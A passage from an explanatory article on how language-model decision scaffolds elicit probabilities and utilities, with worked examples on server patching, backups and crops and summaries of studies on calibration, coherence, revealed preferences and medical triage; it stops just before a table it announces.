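Chen and colleagues' DecisionFlow uses a table instead of a graph. The model lists the options, the attributes that matter and any constraints, then gives each attribute of each option a value and a weight. It drops attributes whose weight is too low and adds up the weighted values of the rest for each option. The table has no separate states or later decisions, so the plan "test, then treat if positive" could enter it only as a single option, and the model would have to judge the plan's worth without working through the possible results.

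An omission at the first step carries through to the end. In one of the paper's error cases, the model was instructed to choose between patients and favour care already under way. The text stated that patient A was ready for complex surgery and patient B had just arrived. The model listed the causes of injury and the patients' condition but left out their current treatment status, the only thing the instruction was about.

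Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the later steps matter more than gathering information, although they conclude that gathering information is the foundation of good decisions. On 200 medical triage cases, accuracy was 68.4% when Qwen2.5-7B did every step and 76.5% when GPT-4o took over only the later steps. Having GPT-4o gather the information as well added less than 3 points. Three people who reviewed 80 cases likewise found most mistakes in the scoring and filtering. In another error case, the model scored one strategy at 1.26 and the other at 1.17, then recommended the one with the lower score, a mistake that one line of code would have prevented. However, the triage texts name the patients to choose between, so these results may understate how much gathering information matters when the options are not given.

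Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), three specialists in decision analysis, looked at what happens when the model starts with almost nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses DEX (Decision EXpert), a method that breaks a choice into a tree of criteria with values in words, such as "low" and "high", and combines them using tables of rules. The researchers asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 for criteria for buying a new electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000, and both returned long, organised lists within about a minute. The researchers judged this the most valuable thing chatbots can do for the method and thought it could save days or weeks of work. They compared the trees that the chatbots then built to the work of the best university students. These are impressions rather than measurements, though they come from experts who know the method well.

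The chatbots did worse at keeping the whole model consistent. ChatGPT's tree needed 20 separate tables, and Bohanec and colleagues warn that a chatbot can change such tables unpredictably during a conversation. They recommend starting with a chatbot and moving to dedicated software. Even the one table they print as an example of a complete one has no rows for the highest of the tree's five price bands, above €35,000. The gap does no harm here because the buyer won't spend that much, but dedicated software would have detected it.

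The study also framed the decision more narrowly than one might want. All five options that ChatGPT evaluated were new electric cars, which left out keeping the old car or buying a used one. ChatGPT answered the question as asked, but a human analyst might first have asked why the buyer wanted a new car. Simon and Siebert reached a similar view of objectives, the things a decision-maker wants to achieve, after comparing lists from four chatbots with those of professional analysts in six published studies. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports that they found the chatbots useful for brainstorming but still want a person involved.

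### When the best option is missing

In the server problem, patching at once beat waiting until the weekend with an 8% risk of a break-in. But "wait" meant waiting until the weekend whatever happened in between, because the problem had only one decision. (Marom's UtilityMax has the same limit, since its diagram has the model's answer as the only decision.)

Suppose the software's maker will announce tomorrow which settings leave a server exposed. There is a 25% chance that this server is exposed and, if it is, a 32% chance of a break-in before the weekend, so the overall chance of a break-in is the same 8%. A quarter of that risk, or 2%, comes before the announcement. The agent can wait one day and patch only if the server is exposed.

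| Option | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Patch now | 10 |
| Wait until the weekend | 0.08 × 200 = 16 |
| Wait for the announcement, then patch if exposed | 0.02 × 200 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 |

The recommendation is now to wait, although the solver and the first two rows haven't changed. Someone who audited only those two rows would have found correct arithmetic and a sound probability. The new option depends on new judgments, including the 2% risk before the announcement. If that risk were above 3.75%, patching now would be best again, and a flaw that attackers exploit within hours could easily be that dangerous.

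This is an old worry about decision analysis. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, discusses the criticism that breaking a decision into parts and recombining them can distort the problem or suppress "soft" or "fragile" considerations. For the server, one such consideration might be whether customers would feel deceived if they learned that the firm had known about the flaw and waited. This has no obvious numerical value, so a model filling in a table may well leave it out. Howard still considers decision analysis the most effective decision-making method yet proposed, and thinks attention to such concerns can only improve it.

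The usual reply is that people can inspect and correct an explicit structure. Hahm and colleagues give this as a reason for using diagrams, and *IDEA* lets a user edit the parameters directly. *ABDA-NL* (2026) applies the idea strictly, although it computes the consequences of arguments rather than expected utilities. Its language model turns a user's plain English into a formal statement, which the user sees before the system applies it.

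The reply is convincing for wrong entries, because a reader can see and question them. It is weaker for omissions, because a reader can notice that the third row is missing only by thinking of it independently. A model that answers in ordinary prose may also fail to think of waiting a day, but it can still recommend waiting if the idea comes up halfway through its answer. A scaffold can't do this once it has fixed its list of options. Letting the agent revise the diagram as it works, as Hahm and colleagues do, partly removes this disadvantage.

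A designer can also include a few standard options in every problem, such as asking the user, gathering more information and doing nothing. If the estimates are accurate, an extra option can never make the solver's choice worse, because the solver can ignore it. But when the estimates are rough, the option that looks best may be the one the model has overrated most, and the solver will pick it. For example, if the agent waits because the model wrongly expects the announcement tomorrow, it will leave the server open to attack for a day and learn nothing.

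## Getting probabilities from the model

The server agent patches because the model estimated the probability of an attack at 0.08. It would have waited if the estimate had been 0.04. The estimate depends on what the model learned in training, what it has read about the server, and how the code prompts the model for it. Decision analysts use the term *elicitation* for obtaining a probability through structured questions.

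### Numbers, words, repeated answers and bets

The most direct way is to ask for a number. In one prompt from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), the model reads a patient's profile, reasons about it, and ends with a probability between 0 and 1 that the patient has chronic kidney disease. To guard against belief shift, Yamin and colleagues include the evidence and the event in their question but leave out actions and payoffs. They also ask the question in a fresh context, separate from the decision.

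Other designers ask the model for phrases such as "likely" instead of numbers. *IDEA* gives the usual reason, which is that people write these phrases far more often than exact probabilities, so models trained on human text use them more consistently. The phrases must then be converted into numbers. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets "very unlikely" to 0, "unlikely" to 0.2 and "somewhat unlikely" to 0.4. If the server's code used that scale, it would patch at "unlikely" and wait at "very unlikely", and no phrase could represent 0.04 or 0.08. *IDEA* instead estimates the value of each phrase. When fixed values were used in its place, the average accuracy of Qwen-3-32B on five sets of decisions fell from 78.6% to 71.8%. However, *IDEA* fits the values to the model's own answers and not to what later happened, so "unlikely" could still be set to 0.2 for events that occur one time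 in fifty.

Since a model can answer differently on each run, Yamin and colleagues ask for each probability five times and average the answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's repeated answers varied most for probabilities in the middle of the scale. Averaging works best when the model reasons afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. At that ratio, the average of five answers has 60% of the variance of a single answer if all five follow the same piece of reasoning, and 20% if the model reasons afresh for each.

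Averaging several runs does not remove an error they all share. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries to vary the errors by having the model answer as five different experts. The averages predicted how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points for the two strongest models. But the prompt included the success rates of all the other agents, which is much more help than a security notice gives. A model can also list several weighted estimates in a single reply. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares this format with the plain question.

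Smolin and Wilder infer the model's probability from the bets it accepts instead of asking for it. Each bet gains *r* points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, so it is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). If the model accepts at 19 to 1 but declines at 9 to 1, its implied probability is between 0.05 and 0.10. Patching the server is itself a 19-to-1 bet, because it saves 190 if attackers come and wastes 10 if they don't.

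A real bet gives people a reason to answer honestly, but a model has nothing to win or lose. A bet also brings payoffs into the question. Smolin and Wilder found that their weaker models often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to act on an equivalent rule stated as a threshold. For a scaffold that does its own arithmetic, asking for the probability as a number seems better.

### Sixteen questions about one case

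All of these formats assume that the model has a stable estimate to report. Smolin and Wilder tested this assumption on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a number, two offered a choice of five degrees or ranges of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, mostly with varying stakes.

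They then fitted a single hidden number to each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They required a higher number to make every "yes" more likely, so that it could not encode arbitrary behaviour. They inferred the number from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), where chance would give 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

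The stated probability measured this belief well in the best models, where it recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer measure of the belief, and the belief itself was less predictive.

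This is the best evidence so far that asking a strong model for one number is enough, though a model's beliefs can be consistent and still false. Concordance also depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that halved them all would score just as well, but the server agent would then wait when it should patch. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the belief at which each model switches from "no" to "yes". GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the threshold in its instructions, while Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched further from it, by amounts that depended on the wording.

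*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* provides a way to check whether a stated probability omits evidence that the model uses in its choices. Suppose the model gives many servers the same 0.08 probability of being attacked, and attackers later hit 12% of those it would patch but only 4% of those it would leave. Its choices must then reflect evidence missing from the stated probability, and code that receives only that probability can't use the evidence. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on the beliefs they had inferred, the capable models' choices contained little extra information about the outcome.

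### Testing calibration against outcomes

To test a model's calibration, researchers collect past cases with known outcomes that the model hasn't seen and ask it for a probability in each. They then group similar answers and compare the average probability in each group with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

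Neither measure captures how good the agent's decisions are. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of 100 flaws like the one in the server: 8 of the 20 that look dangerous and 2 of the 80 that look safe. As before, the agent patches a flaw when the probability of exploitation is above 0.05.

| Forecasts for the dangerous and the safe flaws | Calibration error | Brier score | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
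| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 0.40 and 0.025 | 0 | 0.068 | 6 |
| 0.80 and 0.025 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 6 |
| 0.40 and 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 10 |

The forecaster in the third row is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but its errors cause no extra loss because 0.8 and 0.4 lead to the same action. The forecaster in the last row has almost the best Brier score, but its small error is enough to cross the threshold, so the agent patches everything and loses as much as if it had never looked at the individual flaws. A designer should therefore test calibration near the probabilities at which the decision changes. This takes many cases when events are rare, since 80 flaws with a true rate of 2.5% produce only two attacks.

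Published results mostly concern public events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no background text. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). Answering every question with the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, so the models' probabilities carried some information about the individual questions, but not much. The newest of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did no better than their predecessors.

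Systems that can look things up do far better. In a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its objection is fair, and the institute plans a new round of human forecasts.

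An agent, however, needs probabilities about a particular server or supplier, and a model that forecasts elections well may not forecast these well. Even corrections for overconfidence can fail to transfer. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the usual methods, which learn an adjustment from past forecasts, made calibration worse on 3,208 newer questions from another market. Another option is to train the model itself. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), rewarding accurate probabilities lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error on 965 new questions. The safest data for either approach are the agent's own logs of forecasts and outcomes.

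### Testing coherence without outcomes

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 is coherent, but badly calibrated if it rains on only half of those days. Coherence is easier to test than calibration because one needs only the model's answers, without also knowing what happened.

The simplest test asks for the probability of an event and, in a separate call, the probability that it doesn't happen. The two should add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B violated this rule by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the chance it assigned to the first word of its answer, another common method. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) had found that models of the time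 failed basic tests of this kind under several ways of asking. Writing the number down may lose information, since *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) obtained coherent probabilities from models' internal representations of the text. Most scaffolds can't use those representations because they run on commercial models that return only words.

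A harder test checks whether a probability matches the one calculated from its parts. For the announcement about exposed settings, the code queries the model separately for the overall chance of a break-in, the chance that the server is exposed, and the chance of a break-in with and without exposure. If the model gives a 0.25 chance that the server is exposed, a 0.32 chance of a break-in if it is, and 0 if it isn't, the overall chance should be 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.08. If it gives 0.04 when queried directly, the agent will patch or wait depending on which estimate the programmer chose to use.

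Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this test on seven recent models. They read records such as an inspection log and had to judge both a hidden cause and an outcome that depended on it. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which treat a move from 1% to 2% about as seriously as one from 33% to 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points on these problems, and 0.37 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. At the server's threshold of 0.05, a gap of 0.12 would move the answer to 0.056, and a gap of 0.37 would move it to 0.071. (Potash used only outcomes with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so rare events may behave differently.)

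Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. GLM's answers mostly scattered around agreement, so averaging them would help. Asking Gemini again would not remove the persistent part. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 40 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and was less coherent.

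A large gap between two answers that should agree is a useful warning of error. In every model, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with gaps below 0.1. This is partly automatic, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work that also found more consistent forecasters to be more accurate. But a small gap doesn't mean the answers are accurate, and code can hide inconsistency. For example, DeLLMa's probabilities add up to 1 only because its program rescales them.

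### Building a probability from factors

Potash found that when the direct answer and the answer built from parts disagree, neither is consistently more accurate, even though each part is an easier question. Where the gap was large, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

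BIRD is the best-known scaffold that relies on the parts. For the server, the model would first describe situations that make an attack more or less likely, then summarise them as factors, such as whether working attack code is public and whether the server is reachable from the internet. Next it would rate up to 128 random combinations of factor values on the seven-phrase scale. A program finds a probability *p*ⱼ for each factor value that best reproduces these ratings when combined by

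P(attack) = Π *p*ⱼ / (Π *p*ⱼ + Π (1 − *p*ⱼ)),

where Π means multiplying over the factors. Finally, the model reads the actual notice and marks which values it implies. For a factor that the notice doesn't mention, the program gives every value the same probability.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 350 pairs of conditions. People had judged which condition in each pair better supported an outcome, or whether the two supported it equally. With Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD's probabilities scored 0.588 on F1, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1. Probabilities from the model itself scored 0.303, no better than guessing. But the model scored 0.511 when it saw both conditions at once and gave no probabilities, so part of its difficulty was having to rate each condition alone. BIRD improved decisions less. With Llama 3.1, it chose the right outcome 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more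 often than step-by-step reasoning, and with Llama 2 it did worse on two of three datasets. *IDEA*, which proposes a competing method, later found that with Qwen-3-32B, BIRD chose correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for simply asking the model for a number.

BIRD's formula treats the factors as separate pieces of evidence, so it can count the same evidence twice, as the doctor's solver did with the repeated blood test. Two values that each give a probability of 0.75 combine to 0.9, even if the second ("blogs warn that attacks are easy") only repeats the first ("attack code is public"). BIRD also treats the factors that the notice leaves open as independent. *IDEA* adds terms for pairs of factors that interact. It also has the model fill in all the unknown factors together, 50 times, so that values that tend to occur together do so in the samples. Removing the interaction terms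 lowered accuracy with Qwen-3-32B by 7.6 points.

### Two failures with a common cause

Dependence between unknowns can reverse a decision even when every single probability is right. Suppose a project keeps its data in a main copy and a backup, and each fails with probability 0.1. The project gains 3 unless both fail, in which case it loses 100. Declining it is worth 0. If *j* is the probability that both fail, the expected value is

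3 × (1 − *j*) − 100 × *j* = 3 − 103*j*.

Given the two probabilities of 0.1, *j* can be anything from 0, if the copies never fail together, to 0.1, if they always do.

| Chance that the backup fails if the main copy does | Chance that both fail | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.29 | 0.029 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.15 |
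| 1 | 0.1 | −7.30 |

A scaffold that multiplies its probabilities, as DeLLMa does, will calculate the chance that both copies fail as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and accept the project. If the backup has a 50% chance of failing once the main copy has failed, the correct figure is 0.05, and accepting is a mistake. The error does not show in the recorded values of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.97.

To check for this, the code first solves for the break-even point, *j* = 3/103, or about 0.029. With a failure rate of 0.1, this means that the backup's chance of failing after the main copy has failed must stay below 0.29. The code then asks for that chance directly: "Suppose you learn that the main copy has failed. What is the probability that the backup fails too?" It asks the reverse question in a separate call, and also how likely the backup is to fail if the main copy survives. (If the agent's own action might cause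 a failure, the question needs different wording.)

The model's answers can be checked against each other. Because both copies fail equally often, the two "if the other fails" probabilities must be equal. If they are 0.5 and each copy's overall failure rate is 0.1, the backup's chance of failing when the main copy survives must be about 0.056, since 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.1. If the model gives 0.1 for that chance, its answers imply an overall failure rate of 0.14 for the backup.

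Suppose the model answers 0.5 to the first question and 0.2 to the reverse. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 by one calculation and 0.02 by the other, and the expected value is −2.15 or 0.94. If both estimates had been below 0.029, the agent could have gone ahead despite the contradiction. Here they fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so averaging them would produce a decision without a good reason for it.

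Sampling whole scenarios, as *IDEA* does, works less well for such rare combinations. Fifty samples would contain on average 0.5 double failures if *j* is 0.01 and 2.5 if it is 0.05, which is too few to tell the two values apart reliably. It is also unclear how far models' forecasting skill extends to conditional questions, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists first among the open challenges for AI forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a forecast of what happens if the main copy fails can be checked only in the one case in ten where it does.

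Asking what could make both copies fail at once may be more productive. If a single fault would destroy both and they otherwise fail independently, a 2.3% chance of that fault is enough to make the project a bad bet. An agent can check whether the same script writes to both copies or whether they share a password, then ask the model for the probabilities again with the answer included in the evidence.

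## Getting utilities from the model or the user

The server agent also needs to know how bad each outcome is. If its losses, 10 for downtime and 200 for a break-in, come from the firm's accounts, the designer can write them into the code, since a model that reads them in a prompt may fail to apply them. Usually nobody has written such numbers down, so the scaffold can ask the user, add up weighted attributes as DecisionFlow does, have a model rank the possible outcomes as DeLLMa does, or infer the numbers from choices between gambles.

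A rough answer is sometimes enough. At an attack probability of 0.08, patching is better if the loss from a break-in is more than 10 / 0.08 = 125, so the code only needs to ask the server's owner whether a break-in is more than 12.5 times as bad as the downtime. For this reason, Yamin and colleagues put a check in front of their decision-making model. The check assesses whether the user has given enough information about losses to settle the decision, and passes on only the cases where they have.

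### A scale on which differences count

When an agent maximizes expected utility, its choice depends on the order of the outcomes and the sizes of the gaps between their utilities, but not on the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 200 to each of the server's utilities and dividing the results by 200 gives a break-in a utility of 0, downtime 0.95 and no loss 1. Patching is then worth 0.95 and waiting 0.92, so the agent still patches. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) cites the general result, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that any two utility scales for the same preferences differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier.

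If the code has only a ranking of the three outcomes and spaces them evenly, a break-in gets a utility of 0, downtime 0.5 and no loss 1. Patching then scores 0.5 and waiting still scores 0.92, so the agent waits.

For example, a scaffold that converts a user's ranking of $0, $90 and $100 into evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 will value a 60% chance of $100 at 0.6 and a sure $90 at 0.5, so it will give up $90 for a gamble that pays $60 on average. Asking the user to rank the amounts again would not fix the mistake, because the ranking was correct and any score between 0 and 1 for the $90 fits it.

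### Asking about gambles

The standard gamble is the classic way to find the utility of a middle outcome. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The user then chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, with *p* adjusted until she is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the middle outcome also has a utility of *p*. For example, if a user is indifferent between a sure $90 and a 95% chance of $100, the $90 has a utility of 0.95, and the scaffold will choose it over a 60% chance of $100.

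Her answer is above 0.90 because she dislikes risk. If her utility were proportional to money, it would be exactly 0.90. Many people would likewise take a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100. The standard gamble captures this attitude because its question involves a risk. Code can run it as a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer halves the possible range of *p*, so seven answers locate *p* to within 0.01.

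For the server, the question is what risk of a break-in the owner would accept to avoid the downtime. An answer of 5% gives the agent's threshold directly, without the figures 10 and 200. For a single choice between two options, the standard gamble is therefore hardly easier than the decision itself. It is more useful when the same outcomes recur in many decisions, or when several outcomes fall between the best and worst.

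Asking about several outcomes also makes it possible to check the answers against each other. Suppose the owner would accept a 5% risk of a break-in to avoid a short outage and a 25% risk to avoid a day-long one. If a break-in has a disutility of 1, the outages have disutilities of 0.05 and 0.25, so a certain short outage should be as bad to her as a 0.05 / 0.25 = 20% chance of a day-long one. If she says 40%, at least one of her three answers is wrong. If the first answer is the wrong one, the short outage has a disutility of 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The agent's threshold would then be 10%, and it should wait when the probability of a break-in is 8%.

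A language model can answer questions about the user's preferences for her, but its answers are guesses. A scaffold should label them as guesses and show them to her, since she can correct a figure such as "5%" only if she sees it.

A model might weight attributes, giving security 0.7 and uptime 0.3, but those weights mean little until someone fixes the ends of each scale. A weight of 0.7 is probably far too high if the worst security outcome on the list is one leaked password, and may be too low if it is a leak of the whole customer database. Even good weights for outcomes that are certain don't reflect an attitude to risk, so one has to check the totals against a gamble or two before averaging them over uncertain states. The DEX method can't supply utilities because it only puts options into ordered classes such as "low" and "high".

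### What a ranking leaves out

The gaps between DeLLMa's Bradley-Terry scores reflect how reliably one scenario ranks above another, not how much better it is. Any competent model will always rank $100 above $90 and $90 above $0, so its rankings don't show that the second difference is larger. Two job offers with different strengths might split its answers 60 to 40, for a gap of only 0.4, even if the choice between them matters far more than $10.

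When the rankings are perfectly consistent, the fit has no finite solution, because larger gaps always match the data better. Software usually adds a small penalty on large scores, which spaces the outcomes evenly. For the three amounts of money, this gives 0, 0.5 and 1 again.

The spacing then depends on what else is on the list. With $20 and $50 added, the $90 is the fourth lowest of the five amounts and scores 0.75, so the scaffold keeps it. With $95 and $98 added instead, it scores 0.25, and the scaffold would give it up for a 30% chance of $100, even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

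The same thing can happen with crops. In this invented example, three seasons are equally likely:

| | Apples | Avocados |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Season 1 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Season 2 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Season 3 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Average revenue | $9,667 | $7,000 |
| Average score, with the six results ranked from 5 (best) to 0 | 2 | 3 |

A scaffold that averages the scores recommends avocados, which bring in $2,667 less than apples on average. The ranking would be the same if the best apple season brought in $9,000 instead of $20,000, though avocados would then have the higher average revenue. With two fruits, averaging ranks picks the one more likely to earn more when a season is drawn at random for each. A cautious farmer might prefer avocados anyway, but she should decide how much risk to accept, and here the attitude to risk is a by-product of the fitting method.

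DeLLMa's accuracy scores could not reveal this problem, because they measured only how often the chosen fruit earned the most, not by how much. Liu and colleagues also report the earnings from each choice as a share of the best possible earnings, which tests a utility function better.

When the outcome is an amount of money, the simplest fix is to have the model forecast numbers from which code can calculate the revenue, so no ranking is needed. Otherwise, the designer can include some gambles in the list to be ranked. If $0 scores 0, $90 scores 0.5 and $100 scores 1, then a 60% chance of $100 has an expected score of 0.6 and should rank above a sure $90. If the user ranks it below, the scores shouldn't be averaged to compute expected utility.

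### Costs and values implied by a model's choices

If nobody supplies utilities, the model may bring its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure them in 23 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike, and had the models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". Most questions went to the model ten times, in both orders. They then fitted a score μ and a variance σ² to each outcome so that

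P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root is 1, a model that prefers *x* 84% of the time puts it 1 point above *y*, and one that prefers it 98% of the time puts it 2 points above. As with Bradley-Terry, the spacing comes from consistency.

Larger models made more orderly choices. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues also added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted score with the average score of its prizes, which is the test that matters for a scaffold. The gap between the two shrank as models got larger. This is evidence that large models' scores are more than a ranking, but a smaller average error doesn't guarantee that the spacing between any particular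 pair of outcomes is right.

Their most quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It comes from fitting a curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the scores for *N* lives in each country and finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility. Small errors in the fit can change such ratios a lot. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in *b* produces a ratio of 10, and an error of 0.5 in that gap would change the ratio to about 6 or 16. The curve would also be an odd utility function for a scaffold. Under a logarithmic curve, saving ten lives for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between saving 1 and saving 100, which saves 50.5 on average. A public-health agency might reject that degree of risk aversion as firmly as the bias between countries.

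Researchers also disagree about what the answers mean. When a comparison was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference in a format with no option for it, and averaging over both orders did make the fitted scores predict other choices better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* instead counts a model's choices as preferences only if they don't depend on the label. Under either reading, a scaffold should ask in both orders. A more serious limit is that picking "A" has no consequences. When the questions were open-ended, even the largest models named their highest-scoring outcome only a little over 60% of the time.

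In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work from decisions under uncertainty instead, so their method is a standard gamble in reverse. Suppose an agent patches whenever its stated probability of an attack is above 0.02. It then acts as if a missed attack were (1 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 49 times as costly as a needless patch, while the firm's own figures give 19. Real choices don't follow an exact threshold, so they assume that the chance of an action is proportional to exp(−expected cost) and find the costs that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful, because doubling every cost along with the randomness would predict the same choices.

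They applied this to four medical tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes, in which GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They also asked each model to report the costs it would use. Combined with the model's own probabilities, the self-reported costs matched 24 to 60% of its decisions, while the inferred costs matched 61 to 82%. This comparison favors the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, which a near-zero cost of deferring reproduces but does little to explain. Even so, the self-reported costs matched decisions poorly. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its own stated costs less often than choosing at random among the three actions would have.

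Yamin and colleagues contrast this with *Utility Engineering*, since revealed preferences described the models' actions better than stated preferences did. However, they used self-reported cost ratios as the stated preferences, and did not test whether scores from thousands of forced choices would have predicted the diagnoses.

The models' utilities changed with the prompt, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to extract them. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if they assigned deferring a lower utility. GPT-5 with high reasoning behaved like an expected-utility maximiser with a single set of utilities in every decision when the probability was its own earlier estimate. But these utilities differed from the ones it had used when the prompt gave no probability.

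*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to emergency triage, using 1,248 written cases and six models at three reasoning settings each. One query asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and a separate one asked whether to send the patient. When the prompt did not specify how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, the ratio implied by the answers varied widely between models and shifted when the same model reasoned more or less. A designer who leaves this ratio out of the prompt therefore relies on the model's implied one, which may change with the reasoning setting.

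The study began with ChatGPT Health, which in an earlier test had caught only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The model reportedly behind it, GPT-5-mini, was good at telling which patients were at higher risk. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase. The researchers conclude that much of the failure came from unstated priorities. That seems right but incomplete, because a change of priorities alone should have increased both necessary and unnecessary referrals. They concede that priorities don't explain the whole gap and that they couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself. The main comparison also rests on 64 emergency cases. Cases came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's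 race and sex, so there were probably only four distinct emergencies.

Inferred utilities can also compensate for errors in the model's probabilities. If clinicians consider a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral should be a probability of 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17. But suppose only 17% of the patients to whom a model assigns a probability of 0.30 need emergency care. The threshold for that model should then be 0.30, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3 instead of 5. Yamin and colleagues suggest finding this adjusted ratio from a sample of cases that the hospital has reviewed. This should work well as long as nobody mistakes the 2.3 for the clinicians' values and reuses it with another model.

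### Why the chosen option disappoints

Utilities will contain errors whether they come from the model or the user, and choosing the option with the highest estimated expected utility favours options that were overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates for all the options are right on average. Suppose ten options are equally good and the errors in their estimated expected utilities are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. The excess is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

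The effect fades when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a table in the original paper, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

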